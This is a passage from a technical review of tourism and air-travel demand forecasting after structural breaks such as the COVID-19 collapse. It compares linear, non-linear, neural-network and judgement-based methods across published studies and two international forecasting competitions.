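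Removing the test series from the training data doesn't solve this. If a network is trained on Spanish and Italian arrivals through 2023, its training data still contain a great deal of information about how Greek arrivals recovered. A fair test on 2020 requires a network trained only on data from before the crash, and today's models should be tested on months after their training data end. The linear models used for comparison in both tests should include one with an intercept correction and one estimated mainly on recent data.

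## Did non-linear models forecast travel series better after a break?

Saayman and Botha (2017) make one of the most direct claims that non-linear models forecast travel series better after a break. In *Non-linear models for tourism demand forecasting*, they compared forecasts of tourist arrivals at a seasonal destination where arrivals had a structural break. Their linear benchmarks were the seasonal naive forecast and SARIMA. The alternatives were an unobserved components model, singular spectrum analysis and a smooth transition autoregression (STAR), in which persistence changes gradually with the state of the series. They concluded that the non-linear forecasts were more accurate, although the linear methods had some advantage at short horizons when there was no break. The break they studied came before the collapse of 2020, since a working paper version, *Evaluating Non-Linear Approaches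 in Forecasting Tourist Arrivals*, appeared in 2015.

Saayman and Botha call all three alternatives non-linear, but the standard forecasts from two of them, unobserved components models and singular spectrum analysis, are linear in past values.

### Unobserved components models

An unobserved components model splits each observation into parts that nobody can observe separately. The usual version for monthly data, called the basic structural model, is

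$$y_t = \mu_t + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \beta_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the level, $\beta_t$ is the slope of the trend, $\gamma_t$ is the seasonal effect and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that affects a single month. The level and slope have their own shocks, $\eta_t$ and $\zeta_t$, so both can drift. The seasonal effects can also change slowly, and any twelve in a row add up to about zero.

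The analyst first estimates how large each kind of shock usually is. A procedure called the Kalman filter then works through the series month by month. It forecasts the next value, compares the forecast with the outcome, and divides the error among the level, slope and seasonal effect.

The simplest version has only a level and noise. The share of each error that goes to the level settles at

$$K = \frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

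where $q$ is the variance of the level shocks divided by the variance of the noise. If $q$ is 0.1, $K$ is 0.27, and a fall from 100 to 40 lowers the estimated level to 83.8. If $q$ is 1, $K$ is 0.62 and the level drops to 62.9. This is exponential smoothing, with the fraction derived from the variances. A simple ARIMA model of monthly changes gives the same forecasts.

Adding a slope can make the forecasts worse after a sudden fall. If 80% of each error goes to the level and 20% to the slope, the estimated slope in the example series drops from zero to −12 points a month in month 0 and doesn't become positive until month 6. A forecast made in month 2 for month 12 is about −25, but the actual value is 83.1.

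A forecaster can prevent this by allowing a very large level shock in month 0 only. The level then drops to 40 at once and the slope barely moves. This makes the model a break-adjusted method, but it still has to estimate the speed of the recovery from later months.

### Singular spectrum analysis

Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) looks for patterns that recur in overlapping stretches of a series. De Klerk (2015), in *A comparison of singular spectrum analysis forecasting methods*, recommends it especially for series that combine a trend with seasonality. It has five steps:

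1. The analyst chooses a window length and writes each run of that many successive values as a column of a matrix. With a window of three, the values 40, 46, 51.4 and 56.3 give the columns (40, 46, 51.4) and (46, 51.4, 56.3).
2. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simpler ones, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. A smooth trend usually takes up one or two of them, and a seasonal cycle takes up a pair.
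3. The analyst keeps the first few and discards the rest as noise.
4. Each original value appears along a diagonal of the matrix, so averaging along the diagonals gives a smoothed series.
5. The patterns that remain imply a rule linking each value to the preceding ones, and the forecast applies this rule.

With a window of length $L$, the recurrent version of the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \alpha_1 \tilde y_T + \alpha_2 \tilde y_{T-1} + \dots + \alpha_{L-1}\tilde y_{T-L+2}$$

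where $\tilde y$ is the smoothed series. For later months, the forecasts themselves take the place of the missing observations.

SSA can describe the example series exactly. It obtains coefficients of 1.9 and −0.9 from the four values in step 1, and these give the right forecast for every later month. But the coefficients are very sensitive to noise in such a short record. If the value in month 3 is one point lower, the coefficients become about 2.57 and −1.67, and the forecasts peak at 56 in month 4 and fall below zero in month 8.

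Longer windows make the method less sensitive. *Forecasting Accuracy Evaluation of Tourist Arrivals* (Hassani, Silva and colleagues, 2017) used windows of 36 to 60 months. But soon after a fall, nearly all of those months predate it, so the old patterns dominate.

### What the comparison can show

Once the analyst has estimated the variances or extracted the patterns, both methods forecast with a weighted sum of past values, which makes them linear. The weights come from the data, but so do the coefficients of an AR(1), which is also a linear model. An unobserved components model can be made non-linear, for example by adding hidden regimes, but the basic structural model is linear.

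Only STAR, of the three methods, is non-linear in the usual sense. The group's success may partly reflect linear models whose level, slope and seasonal pattern can adapt. It would be evidence for non-linearity only to the extent that STAR beat the other two. Saayman and Botha also don't list a break-adjusted SARIMA, such as one with a dummy variable or an intercept correction.

Unobserved components models have not consistently beaten ARIMA in other travel comparisons. Hassani and colleagues cite three in which ARIMA models did better: Kulendran and Witt's on business travel, Vu and Turner's on Thailand, and Kim and Moosa's on Australia. In the business travel study, ARIMA did better only at short horizons, and no model beat the naive forecast at longer ones.

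SSA has a better record. De Klerk notes that it has beaten SARIMA on series with a trend and seasonality. *Forecasting tourist arrivals using multivariate singular spectrum analysis* (Saayman and de Klerk, 2019) forecasts arrivals in South Africa from five continents. Analysing several series together was more accurate than analysing each one alone in all but one case, with the largest gains at long horizons. These results favour one kind of linear method over another.

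Markov-switching models, which have hidden regimes, are a clearer test of non-linearity. Botha and Saayman, in *Do Business Cycle Dynamics Improve the Forecasting Accuracy of the Tourism Demand Cycle?*, found that these models gave the best or second-best forecasts of South Africa's tourism cycle at every horizon. The study forecast the demand cycle, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict the number of arrivals after a collapse.

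### European arrivals from 2011 to 2013

Hassani and colleagues compared nine methods on monthly arrivals in ten European countries. They chose and fitted the models on data from January 2000 to April 2011 and tested them on data from May 2011 to December 2013. The methods included ARIMA, ETS, TBATS (exponential smoothing with a more flexible seasonal pattern), a small neural network and two versions of SSA.

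The table shows how many countries each method forecast best at each horizon, judged by the published root mean square errors.

| Months ahead | SSA, either version | ARIMA | ETS | TBATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

No method was best at every horizon for any country. Hassani and colleagues write that ETS never gave the best forecast, but in their figures it was best in six of the 50 cases. SSA was best in 31, though including two versions of it in the comparison improved its chances. The recurrent version's errors were 6% to 15% smaller than ARIMA's on average across horizons in nine countries, but 22% larger in Spain.

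The neural network did very badly, with average errors 2.6 to 10 times those of recurrent SSA, depending on the country. It had a single hidden unit and used only two lags, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks. *Forecasting U.S. Tourist arrivals using optimal Singular Spectrum Analysis*, an earlier paper, also compared SSA with ARIMA, exponential smoothing and neural networks, using US arrivals from 1996 to 2012. Its data include the fall in travel after September 2001, but errors averaged over a long test period can't show how the methods did during that fall.

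The European test doesn't test recovery from a crash either. Hassani and colleagues found nine structural breaks in eight of the ten countries, all dated between March and May, when arrivals start to rise towards the summer peak. In a growing series with a strong seasonal pattern, a search for shifts in the mean can easily place a break at the start of a busy season, so these dates probably mark growth more than crises. The comparison shows that, in fairly ordinary years, SSA did well several months ahead and ARIMA was often better one month ahead.

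### Japan after 2011

Guan and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a non-linear method. In their state-dependent model, each coefficient of an autoregression can change with the recent values of the series:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \beta_{t+1}\,(x_{t+1}-x_t)$$

The gradient $\beta$ measures how strongly the coefficient responds to a change in the state $x$, and it can drift over time. The Kalman filter updates the coefficient and the gradient after each forecast error, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold or the shape of a transition in advance.

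When forecasting several months ahead, the original version holds the gradients fixed, so the coefficients change linearly with the forecast values. Guan and colleagues propose two alternatives that use coefficients estimated for similar past states. One smooths the past estimates first to limit the influence of extreme months.

Guan and colleagues tested the models on ten monthly series of arrivals in Japan from 1996 to 2018, nine divided by region and purpose of travel and one for the total. They converted the data to growth over the same month a year earlier. The forecasts begin in January 2011, two months before the earthquake and tsunami. The table shows average root mean square errors relative to a naive forecast, which carries forward the latest growth rate.

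| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-dependent, smoothed | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Exponential STAR | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Logistic STAR | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ARIMA | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| ETS | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

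The state-dependent model was barely better than ARIMA one month ahead, but its error was 27% smaller a year ahead. The exponential STAR model also beat ARIMA at the longer horizons. The logistic STAR model, which can treat a fall differently from a boom, did slightly worse than ARIMA at 12 months because of one series, business travel from North America. Without that series, the logistic model's average ratio would be 0.60 and ARIMA's 0.69.

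On average, the neural network was less accurate than the naive forecast at every horizon. But for business travel from Asia, it had the smallest error of any method one, three and six months ahead. For tourists from North America, its error three months ahead was 2.6 times that of the naive forecast.

The naive forecast is a weak benchmark for annual growth. If arrivals drop from 100 to 40 for one month and then return to 100, annual growth is −60% in that month and +150% a year later. A naive forecast made in the month of the drop predicts −60% for the month in which growth is +150%.

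Always predicting the average growth rate would be much more accurate than repeating the latest one. If the average doesn't change, the error ratio at 12 months would be about 0.71 when growth rates a year apart are uncorrelated, and about 0.58 when their correlation is −0.5, which can happen when falls are temporary. ARIMA's ratio of 0.67 is within this range, so it may have done little better than predicting the average. The state-dependent model's ratio of 0.49 is below the range, which suggests a real gain over the average.

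That gain could have come from adapting to the break rather than from non-linearity. In one simulation, Guan and colleagues applied the state-dependent model to a linear series whose mean shifted abruptly. The model's intercept moved quickly to the new value, as a break-adjusted method should. But the autoregression with drifting coefficients also adapts over time, and it forecast only slightly better than ARIMA a year ahead, so letting the coefficients depend on the state of the series may have helped as well.

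Guan and colleagues also compared their model with a break-adjusted ARIMA model, which had one dummy variable for the 2008 financial crisis and another for the 2011 earthquake. They fitted both models to total arrivals through 2012 and forecast 2013 to 2018. The table shows the errors in percentage points of annual growth.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
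| State-dependent, smoothed | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 14.0 |
| ARIMA with two dummies | 8.4 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 21.5 |

The state-dependent model's error was 14% smaller than the ARIMA model's one month ahead and 35% smaller a year ahead. But arrivals in Japan were booming in these years, not collapsing, and dummies for two earlier shocks can't help a model follow a boom. A year ahead, the ARIMA model's error was slightly larger than the standard deviation of annual growth over the whole record (20.9 points). An intercept correction or a shorter estimation window would have better tested whether a linear model could adapt.

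The significance tests at long horizons also call for caution. Eight years of monthly forecasts contain only eight separate twelve-month periods, so the errors overlap heavily. Guan and colleagues use a test that compares the distributions of two sets of errors and, in its standard form, treats each error as independent. At 12 months, the state-dependent forecasts differed significantly from the naive ones in nine of the ten series, but this result probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

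### Ten European destinations after the pandemic

The largest improvement over a plain linear model in these travel tests came from another linear model. In *Tourism Demand Forecasting in Normal and Crisis Times*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied monthly arrivals in ten European countries. They started with an autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) model, in which arrivals depend on past arrivals and on current and past incomes and relative prices. For the period after 2020, they added an index of travel sentiment and dummy variables for seasons and lockdowns. The equation is linear in the logarithms of the variables.

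An ADL model with twelve lags of several variables has many coefficients, so it can easily fit noise in the data. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk with a method called BayesBag. They resample the data 100 times, estimate the model on each sample using Bayesian priors that pull the coefficients on distant lags towards zero, and average the results.

The "crisis" test covers June to November 2023, more than three years after the fall. The first forecasts used data up to May 2023, and each later round added one more month. The table shows average root mean square errors, in thousands of arrivals, for forecasts based on predicted values of incomes, prices and sentiment.

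| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 332 | 312 | 150 |
| SARIMA | 855 | 1,316 | 645 |
| SARIMA with the extra variables | 783 | 1,142 | 712 |
| ETS | 776 | 1,618 | 733 |
| ADL | 424 | 564 | 263 |
| ADL with BayesBag | 363 | 404 | 109 |

The plain ADL model's errors were 50% to 59% smaller than SARIMA's at these horizons, and BayesBag reduced them further. Adding income, price and sentiment data to SARIMA reduced its errors much less, so those data alone don't explain the difference. The ADL model also included lockdown dummies, which kept the worst months from distorting its other coefficients.

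However, the seasonal naive forecast did almost as well as BayesBag. Its root mean square error was smaller up to three months ahead and larger from four months, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In most of these countries, arrivals had returned to a regular seasonal pattern by the second half of 2022, so repeating the previous year's figures worked well. It worked best in Croatia, where arrivals had levelled off, and worst in Czechia, where they were still rising and BayesBag followed the increase better.

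The ranking would probably have been very different a year earlier, because in mid-2022 a seasonal naive forecast would have repeated the restricted summer of 2021.

These figures also come from few forecasts. Each country has six forecasts made one month ahead but only one made six months ahead, for November 2023. Liu and colleagues call the results in the table ex ante because they used forecasts of the explanatory variables. The comparison is ex post as this report uses the term, because the arrivals were already known when they ran the test.

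Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, BayesBag's root mean square error rose from 103,000 arrivals in 2019 to 363,000 in 2023. But its MASE fell from 0.70 to 0.19, because the divisor for 2023 includes the very large year-on-year changes of 2020 to 2022.

BayesBag's advantage was smaller in 2019. It had the lowest average error one month ahead, but ETS was more accurate three, six and twelve months ahead.

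### Air passengers in Thailand

Comparisons of air travel forecasts after 2020 also tend to test on a late part of the recovery. In *Comparative Evaluation of Event-Based Forecasting Models for Thai Airport Passenger Traffic*, Chaikajonwat and Araveeporn (2026) fitted six methods, all forms of exponential smoothing or ARIMA, to monthly passenger numbers at four airports from 2017 to 2023 and tested them on 2024.

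One of them adjusts Holt's method, which is exponential smoothing with a trend, for the stages of the pandemic. The forecaster labels each month as normal, first lockdown, relief or later wave. For each abnormal type $k$, the method keeps a running estimate of the ratio of actual passengers $A_t$ to the estimated level $L_t$:

$$E_t^{(k)} = \delta\,\frac{A_t}{L_t} + (1-\delta)\,E_{\text{last}}^{(k)}$$

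Here $\delta$ is the weight on the newest ratio, and $E_{\text{last}}^{(k)}$ is the estimate from the most recent month of the same type. The forecast is Holt's usual forecast multiplied by the factor for the type of month ahead, which is 1 for a normal month.

The event-adjusted method was the most accurate at Bangkok's two airports, Suvarnabhumi and Don Mueang. The Holt–Winters method, which models seasonality but does not adjust for events, was the most accurate at Chiang Mai and Phuket, which depend more on seasonal tourism.

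It is hard to tell how much the adjustment itself helped in Bangkok. The adjusted method uses the same equations for the level and trend as the ordinary Holt method. If all the months of 2024 counted as normal, the two methods' forecasts would differ only if they used different smoothing fractions. Any gain would then come from accounting for the pandemic months when choosing those fractions. Such a gain could be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the method can forecast the effect of a new event.

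A forecaster in 2020 would also have had to predict the labels, which Chaikajonwat and Araveeporn took from official policy dates. Using those dates makes the procedure reproducible, but the factor for a relief month is useful only to someone who knows when the relief will begin. The method also has no estimate for a type of month that hasn't yet occurred.

They also cite a test on Thai car sales during the pandemic, in which a method with event factors and a seasonal adjustment had a MAPE of 8.6%, compared with 16.3% for the standard Holt method. The Holt method had no seasonal pattern, so the event factors account for only part of the improvement.

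### LSTM forecasts of the tourism recovery

Neural networks had a mixed record in forecasting tourism before the pandemic. Hassani and colleagues cite Law and Au, whose network beat regressions, exponential smoothing and naive forecasts of Japanese travel to Hong Kong. They also cite Claveria and Torra, who found that networks did not beat ARIMA models for Catalonia, especially at short horizons.

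In 2020, several researchers turned to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which retain information from earlier observations, because a network trained on an earlier epidemic could learn how a sharp drop is followed by a gradual recovery. For *Tourism demand and the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Polyzos, Samitas and Spyridou trained an LSTM on the 2003 SARS outbreak and used it to forecast Chinese arrivals in the United States and Australia. The network predicted that arrivals would return to their earlier level within 6 to 12 months.

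The recovery took far longer. Chinese arrivals in both countries were still well below their 2019 level in 2024.

*The good, the bad and the ugly on COVID-19 tourism recovery* (Fotiadis, Polyzos and Huan, 2021) used two separate methods, an LSTM and a generalized additive model, which adds together smooth curves. Its scenarios forecast that international arrivals would fall by 30.8% to 76.3% and stay down until at least June 2021. The drop did last at least that long, but even the most pessimistic forecast was too optimistic for early 2021. Arrivals in the first five months of that year were 85% below the same months of 2019, according to UN Tourism.

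The gap closed slowly after that. In the first quarter of 2023, 235 million people travelled internationally, 80% of the pre-pandemic number, according to UN Tourism figures that Liu and colleagues cite. Worldwide arrivals came close to their 2019 total only in 2024.

These forecasts predicted the general shape of the recovery correctly but got its speed wrong. SARS affected fewer countries and subsided within months, so it was a poor guide to how long borders would stay closed after 2020.

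This mistake causes a large error in the example series. Suppose a network has learned from an earlier crash in which 40% of the remaining gap closed each month. Starting from 40 in month 0, it forecasts 97.2 for month 6, when the actual value is 68.1. Its forecasts show a sharp drop and a gradual recovery, but an ordinary AR(1) with a persistence of 0.6 gives exactly the same numbers.

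## What worked when the travel recovery had to be forecast in advance?

Most comparisons of travel forecasts are made after the outcomes are known, but two international competitions required teams to submit their forecasts in advance. Both covered 20 destinations and scored forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), with the seasonal naive forecast as the benchmark.

### The 2020 competition

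The journal *Annals of Tourism Research* announced a forecasting competition in July 2020. Three teams took part, named after Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and Africa. They first forecast the four quarters of 2019, an ex post test on a calm year. They then forecast 2020 and 2021, and the organisers scored the forecasts for 2021. *Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19* (Song, Li and Cai, 2022) reports the results.

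The Asia and Pacific team did best for 2019, with an error 22% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. It combined five time-series models by stacking, which sets the models' weights by comparing their past forecasts with the outcomes.

Non-linear methods did poorly in calm conditions in the Africa team's tests, reported in *Visitor arrivals forecasts amid COVID-19* (Kourentzes, Saayman and colleagues, 2021). The best method on data from mid-2017 to 2019 was a form of exponential smoothing that makes quarterly and annual forecasts consistent with each other. Its error was 9% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's, while a random forest's was 8% larger and a neural network's 19% larger. Adding data on economic growth and purchasing power did not consistently improve the forecasts.

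For the pandemic years, each team started with a forecast that assumed no pandemic, then used judgement to reduce it for mild, medium and severe scenarios. The Asia and Pacific team chose when the slump and the recovery would start and end, and set the number of arrivals for each period. The Europe team built an index of each country's exposure to Covid-19 and used it to adjust its forecasts (Liu, Vici and colleagues, 2021, in a paper also called *Visitor arrivals forecasts amid COVID-19*).

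The Africa team asked its analysts whether they expected travel restrictions between pairs of regions in each quarter. Asking about every pair of the 48 countries in its data would have required 9,024 answers from each analyst, so the team grouped the countries into eight regions. If $d$ is the share of analysts who expected restrictions, the team multiplied the no-pandemic forecast by roughly

$$w = \frac{\alpha^{1-d}-1}{\alpha-1}$$

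with $\alpha$ at 10 in the severe scenario and 0.1 in the mild one. In the medium scenario, the multiplier was $1-d$. If half the analysts expected restrictions, the forecast was therefore about 24%, 50% or 76% of the no-pandemic level in the severe, medium and mild scenarios.

The table shows each team's errors, with the average recovery that it predicted in its medium scenario.

| Team | MASE, 2019 | MASE, 2021: mild | Medium | Severe | Predicted recovery, medium |
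|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 1.00 | 7.47 | 4.41 | 2.51 | 36% |
| Europe | 1.18 | 9.10 | 6.09 | 3.35 | 51% |
| Africa | 1.16 | 9.68 | 6.93 | 4.29 | 58% |

Each team's severe scenario was its most accurate, and the organisers counted only each team's best scenario. But a planner in 2020 couldn't have known which one to use. The medium scenarios had a MASE of 4.4 to 6.9, compared with 2.5 to 4.3 for the severe ones.

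The more pessimistic a team was about the recovery, the higher it ranked for accuracy in 2021. The Africa team had been slightly more accurate than the Europe team for 2019, but it was the most optimistic about the recovery and came last. How far a team reduced its forecast mattered much more than which statistical model it started from.

Japan is an extreme example. The Africa team's medium scenario put arrivals in the last quarter of 2021 at 72% of their 2019 level, and even its severe scenario put them at 45%. Japan kept its borders closed to tourists, and arrivals for the whole of 2021 were less than 1% of the 2019 total. Carrying forward the near-zero figure for the second quarter of 2020, which the team already had, would have been far more accurate.

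Pessimism was not always right, however. In Finland and Bulgaria, even the Asia and Pacific team's severe forecasts were much too low.

### The 2023 competition

The journal and the International Institute of Forecasters, a research society, held another competition in 2023, on Chinese travel abroad. China had been the largest source of international tourists before the pandemic and had only just reopened. Teams received arrivals data up to February 2023 and had to submit forecasts by 31 July, using any public data available by then, according to the institute's call for participation, *Tourism Forecasting Competition amid COVID-19 Round II*. They forecast each month from August 2023 to July 2024, which was 6 to 17 months after the last observation. The announced rules again allowed three scenarios and counted the most accurate set.

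Twenty-four teams entered the second tourism forecasting competition. Song, Li and Wu (2026), in *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery*, conclude that combined forecasts generally beat single models and that explanatory indicators improved accuracy.

Explanatory indicators helped more in this recovery than in earlier, calmer periods. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos et al., 2011) found that pure time-series methods were more accurate than models with explanatory variables. When travel is stable, past arrivals already reflect most of the effects of income, prices and distance. In early 2023, past arrivals mostly reflected closed borders, so information about flights and visas could improve forecasts more.

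### A judged end level and a curve

*Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (Li and Ruan, 2026) describes the method that won the competition for point forecasts (single figures without a range). The method combines a starting point for June 2023, a level for July 2024, and a curve joining them.

To estimate the end level, they first forecast travel as if the pandemic had not happened. They tried 17 models on data from before 2020, mostly forms of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and discarded the four least accurate. In a test on 2018 and 2019, a simple average of forecasts had a MASE of 0.95, about the same as exponential smoothing alone, while a stacked combination had a MASE of 0.54. But they chose the stacking weights using the same two years, so the 0.54 partly reflects how closely the weights were fitted to the test data.

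They then multiplied the no-pandemic forecast for July 2024 by a recovery coefficient, $r$. They gave each destination scores from 1 to 5 for its openness to Chinese visitors, its closeness to China and the progress of its recovery. With $s$ as the average score, the coefficient was

$$r = 0.45 + 0.10\,s$$

Australia scored 4, 2 and 3, which gave a coefficient of 0.75. Li and Ruan argue that the formula ties the coefficients to measurable conditions. However, they chose the scores themselves and derived the formula from coefficients they had set by judgement for Canada, Mexico and Hong Kong. The final coefficients don't always follow the formula either. Taiwan's average score implies 0.68, but its coefficient was 0.60.

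They set the starting point by estimating arrivals from February to June 2023 from two sources. One was the number of searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for terms such as "Japan visa" or "Canada travel", which correlated most closely with travel a month later. The other was the number of direct flights from mainland China. They multiplied the latest arrivals figure by the growth in flights since that month, and averaged the result with the search-based estimate.

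They joined the two points with three curves, averaged them, and applied the seasonal pattern from before 2020. The example series shows why the end level matters so much. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line from month 5, when the series stands at 64.6, to month 18. A coefficient of 0.8 makes the end level too low, and the line reaches only 72.9 in month 12, about 10 points below the actual value of 83.1. With the correct end level of 91, the line reaches 78.8, so using a straight line for a curved recovery causes an error of only about 4 points.

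The table compares the average MASE of Li and Ruan's method with four benchmarks supplied by the organisers.

| Method | All 20 destinations | Without Taiwan, Cambodia and Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Ruan | 2.15 | 1.48 |
| SARIMA | 2.42 | 2.63 |
| Naive | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| ETS | 2.82 | 3.22 |
| Seasonal naive | 3.18 | 3.59 |

Over all 20 destinations, the winning method's error was 11% smaller than SARIMA's and 14% smaller than the naive forecast's. Li and Ruan write that it was the best method in 14 destinations, but their figures show 13, because it also lost in Cambodia. Leaving out a method's three worst results always makes it look better, but the last column shows how strongly those three affect the average.

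Li and Ruan cite Saayman and Botha's finding that non-linear methods do better after a break, but the success of Li and Ruan's own forecasts is not much evidence for it. Their models included only one neural network, which had a MASE of 1.33 in the test on 2018 and 2019. Their recovery curves bend over time, but the curves depend on the date and the chosen end level. The response to past arrivals doesn't change with the state of the series.

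### Where the recovery did not come

The method's MASE was 7.85 in Taiwan, 5.05 in Cambodia and 4.79 in Hawaii. The naive forecast's was between 0.35 and 0.55 in all three, which means that arrivals stayed fairly close to their level at the start of 2023, whereas Li and Ruan had forecast a substantial recovery.

Politics held back travel to Taiwan. China had stopped issuing permits for individual trips there in July 2019, and the suspension was still in force. Li and Ruan knew this and gave Taiwan the lowest possible score for policy, but their formula could not produce a low enough coefficient. Even a destination that scored 1 on everything would have had a coefficient of 0.55, so the method could represent a slow recovery but not a market that stayed largely closed.

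Cambodia had the highest policy score and a coefficient of 0.80. Li and Ruan suggest that safety concerns may have kept travellers away. Open borders don't help much if people no longer want to visit, and none of the three scores measured safety directly.

The forecasts for Hawaii averaged about three times the actual number of visitors. Hawaii's coefficient was 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the United States as a whole, and even 0.65 would have been much too high. Li and Ruan gave Hawaii higher scores for both policy and recovery, although the same US visa rules apply there and direct flights from mainland China had not resumed by June 2023.

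In East Asia, by contrast, the method's forecasts were too low because travel to Hong Kong, Macao, Japan and South Korea recovered faster than the coefficients implied.

### The best curve depends on who counts

Li and Ruan later scored the three curves separately. The straight line rises by the same amount each month, the quadratic curve starts slowly and then accelerates, and the logistic curve rises in an S-shape and levels off.

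| Curve | Average MASE | Average weighted by travellers | Destinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.32 | 2.17 | 8 |
| Quadratic | 1.99 | 2.18 | 7 |
| Logistic | 2.81 | 1.49 | 5 |

The quadratic curve did best when all destinations were weighted equally, but the logistic curve did best when they were weighted by number of travellers. Almost all of the logistic curve's disadvantage in the equally weighted average comes from Taiwan, Cambodia and Hawaii, which together received just over 1% of the travellers. In Hong Kong, which received about 40%, the logistic curve had a MASE of 1.18, compared with 3.72 for the straight line and 4.03 for the quadratic curve.

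The simple average suits a researcher who wants a method that works in many places, while an airline planning its total capacity would care more about the average weighted by travellers. The winning method does better on the weighted average because its worst misses were in small markets. Its error is then roughly a third smaller than SARIMA's.

However, the curves had different end levels as well as different shapes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. In Li and Ruan's equations, the recovery coefficient lowers the end of the linear and quadratic curves, but they fitted the logistic curve to the no-pandemic forecasts for December 2023, July 2024 and December 2024 without applying it. The logistic curve therefore ended at an almost full recovery, which was closer to the actual outcome for Hong Kong but badly wrong for Taiwan. A fair test would give all three curves the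 same start and end.

The average of the three curves had a MASE of 2.25 in this later analysis, slightly above the 2.15 in the benchmark comparison. It was less accurate than the quadratic curve but more accurate than the other two. Li and Ruan could not have known in July 2023 which curve would do best, so averaging them was a reasonable choice.

### Asking more experts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery*, used a version of the Delphi method, which combines the opinions of a panel of experts. They made forecasts for the same 20 destinations with ten models, including SARIMA, regressions with changing coefficients and two neural networks. Five experts saw each model's past errors and a graph of its forecasts, then chose the forecasts they considered plausible for each destination. The researchers averaged every forecast that at least one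 expert had chosen.

They then asked tourism professionals to adjust the result, using information on flights, visas and recent arrivals. Of the 400 people they invited, 129 gave valid answers, and more than a third of those 129 worked for travel agents.

The final forecasts had an average MASE of 1.25, compared with 2.15 for Li and Ruan's, and they beat all four benchmarks in 16 destinations. The table compares the two methods in some of the destinations where they differed most.

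| Destination | Li and Ruan | Zhang and colleagues | Best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7.85 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Cambodia | 5.05 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Hawaii | 4.79 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Indonesia | 3.14 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 0.84 | 3.17 | 4.61 |
| Maldives | 0.50 | 2.51 | 1.83 |
| Singapore | 0.74 | 2.17 | 2.99 |
| Australia | 0.48 | 1.63 | 2.69 |

Without Taiwan, Cambodia and Hawaii, the averages are 1.48 for Li and Ruan and 1.39 for Zhang and colleagues, so most of the difference comes from those three places. Li and Ruan were more accurate for 8 of the 20 destinations. The experts did better mainly because they avoided forecasting strong recoveries where none happened.

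Neither paper explains why Li and Ruan won the competition if another team's forecasts had a much lower average error against the same benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the forecasts in their paper are exactly the ones they submitted by the deadline. If they revised them afterwards, the 1.25 did not come from an ex ante test.

Surveys can also measure uncertainty, which a single recovery coefficient cannot. In a 2023 paper on Australia that Li and Ruan cite, Athanasopoulos and colleagues used a large survey of experts to produce a range of possible recovery paths with probabilities. Li and Ruan's intervals were much too narrow. Their 80% intervals contained the actual figure in only about 53% of months, and in none of the twelve months for Hong Kong or Turkey. They based the intervals on the uncertainty in the no-pandemic forecasts, as if the recovery coefficients were known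 exactly.

However, asking more experts doesn't remove errors they all share. Suppose each of 129 experts misjudges the recovery by 20 percentage points in a random direction. Averaging their answers reduces the typical error to less than 2 points. But if they all also overestimate the recovery by 20 points because they expect a border to open too early, the average is still about 20 points too high. The three teams in the 2020 competition worked separately, and all were too optimistic about most destinations.

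### How much came from outside the series?

Li and Ruan tested their method without the judged recovery coefficients, leaving the combination of statistical models, search data and curves. The average MASE rose from 2.25 to 3.68, higher than that of any of the four benchmarks, including the seasonal naive forecast. The forecasts became less accurate for 15 of the 20 destinations.

The judgement that helped may simply have been that travel would be about a quarter below its no-pandemic level. The coefficients averaged 0.76, and Li and Ruan did not test applying that average to every destination, so it is unclear how much scoring each destination separately added to accuracy.

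The search data produced better starting points than the flight data. Across the 16 destinations with both, the average MASE for early 2023 was 1.67 for searches and 2.79 for flights. Much of the difference came from the Maldives, where the flight-based estimate had a MASE of 11.3. Li and Ruan explain that airlines restored flights quickly, but the planes may not have been as full as before, so counting flights overstated the number of passengers. When Li and Ruan weighted destinations by traveller numbers, averaging the two sources was slightly better than using searches alone.

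*Tourism Recovery Nowcasting Based on Combined Survey-Based and Search Engine Data* also reports that combining confidence surveys with search data significantly improved estimates of current tourism after the pandemic. A good estimate of the current level matters less for forecasts a year ahead. For the Maldives, Li and Ruan's combined starting estimates had a MASE of 6.4, but their forecasts for August 2023 to July 2024 had a MASE of about 0.5.

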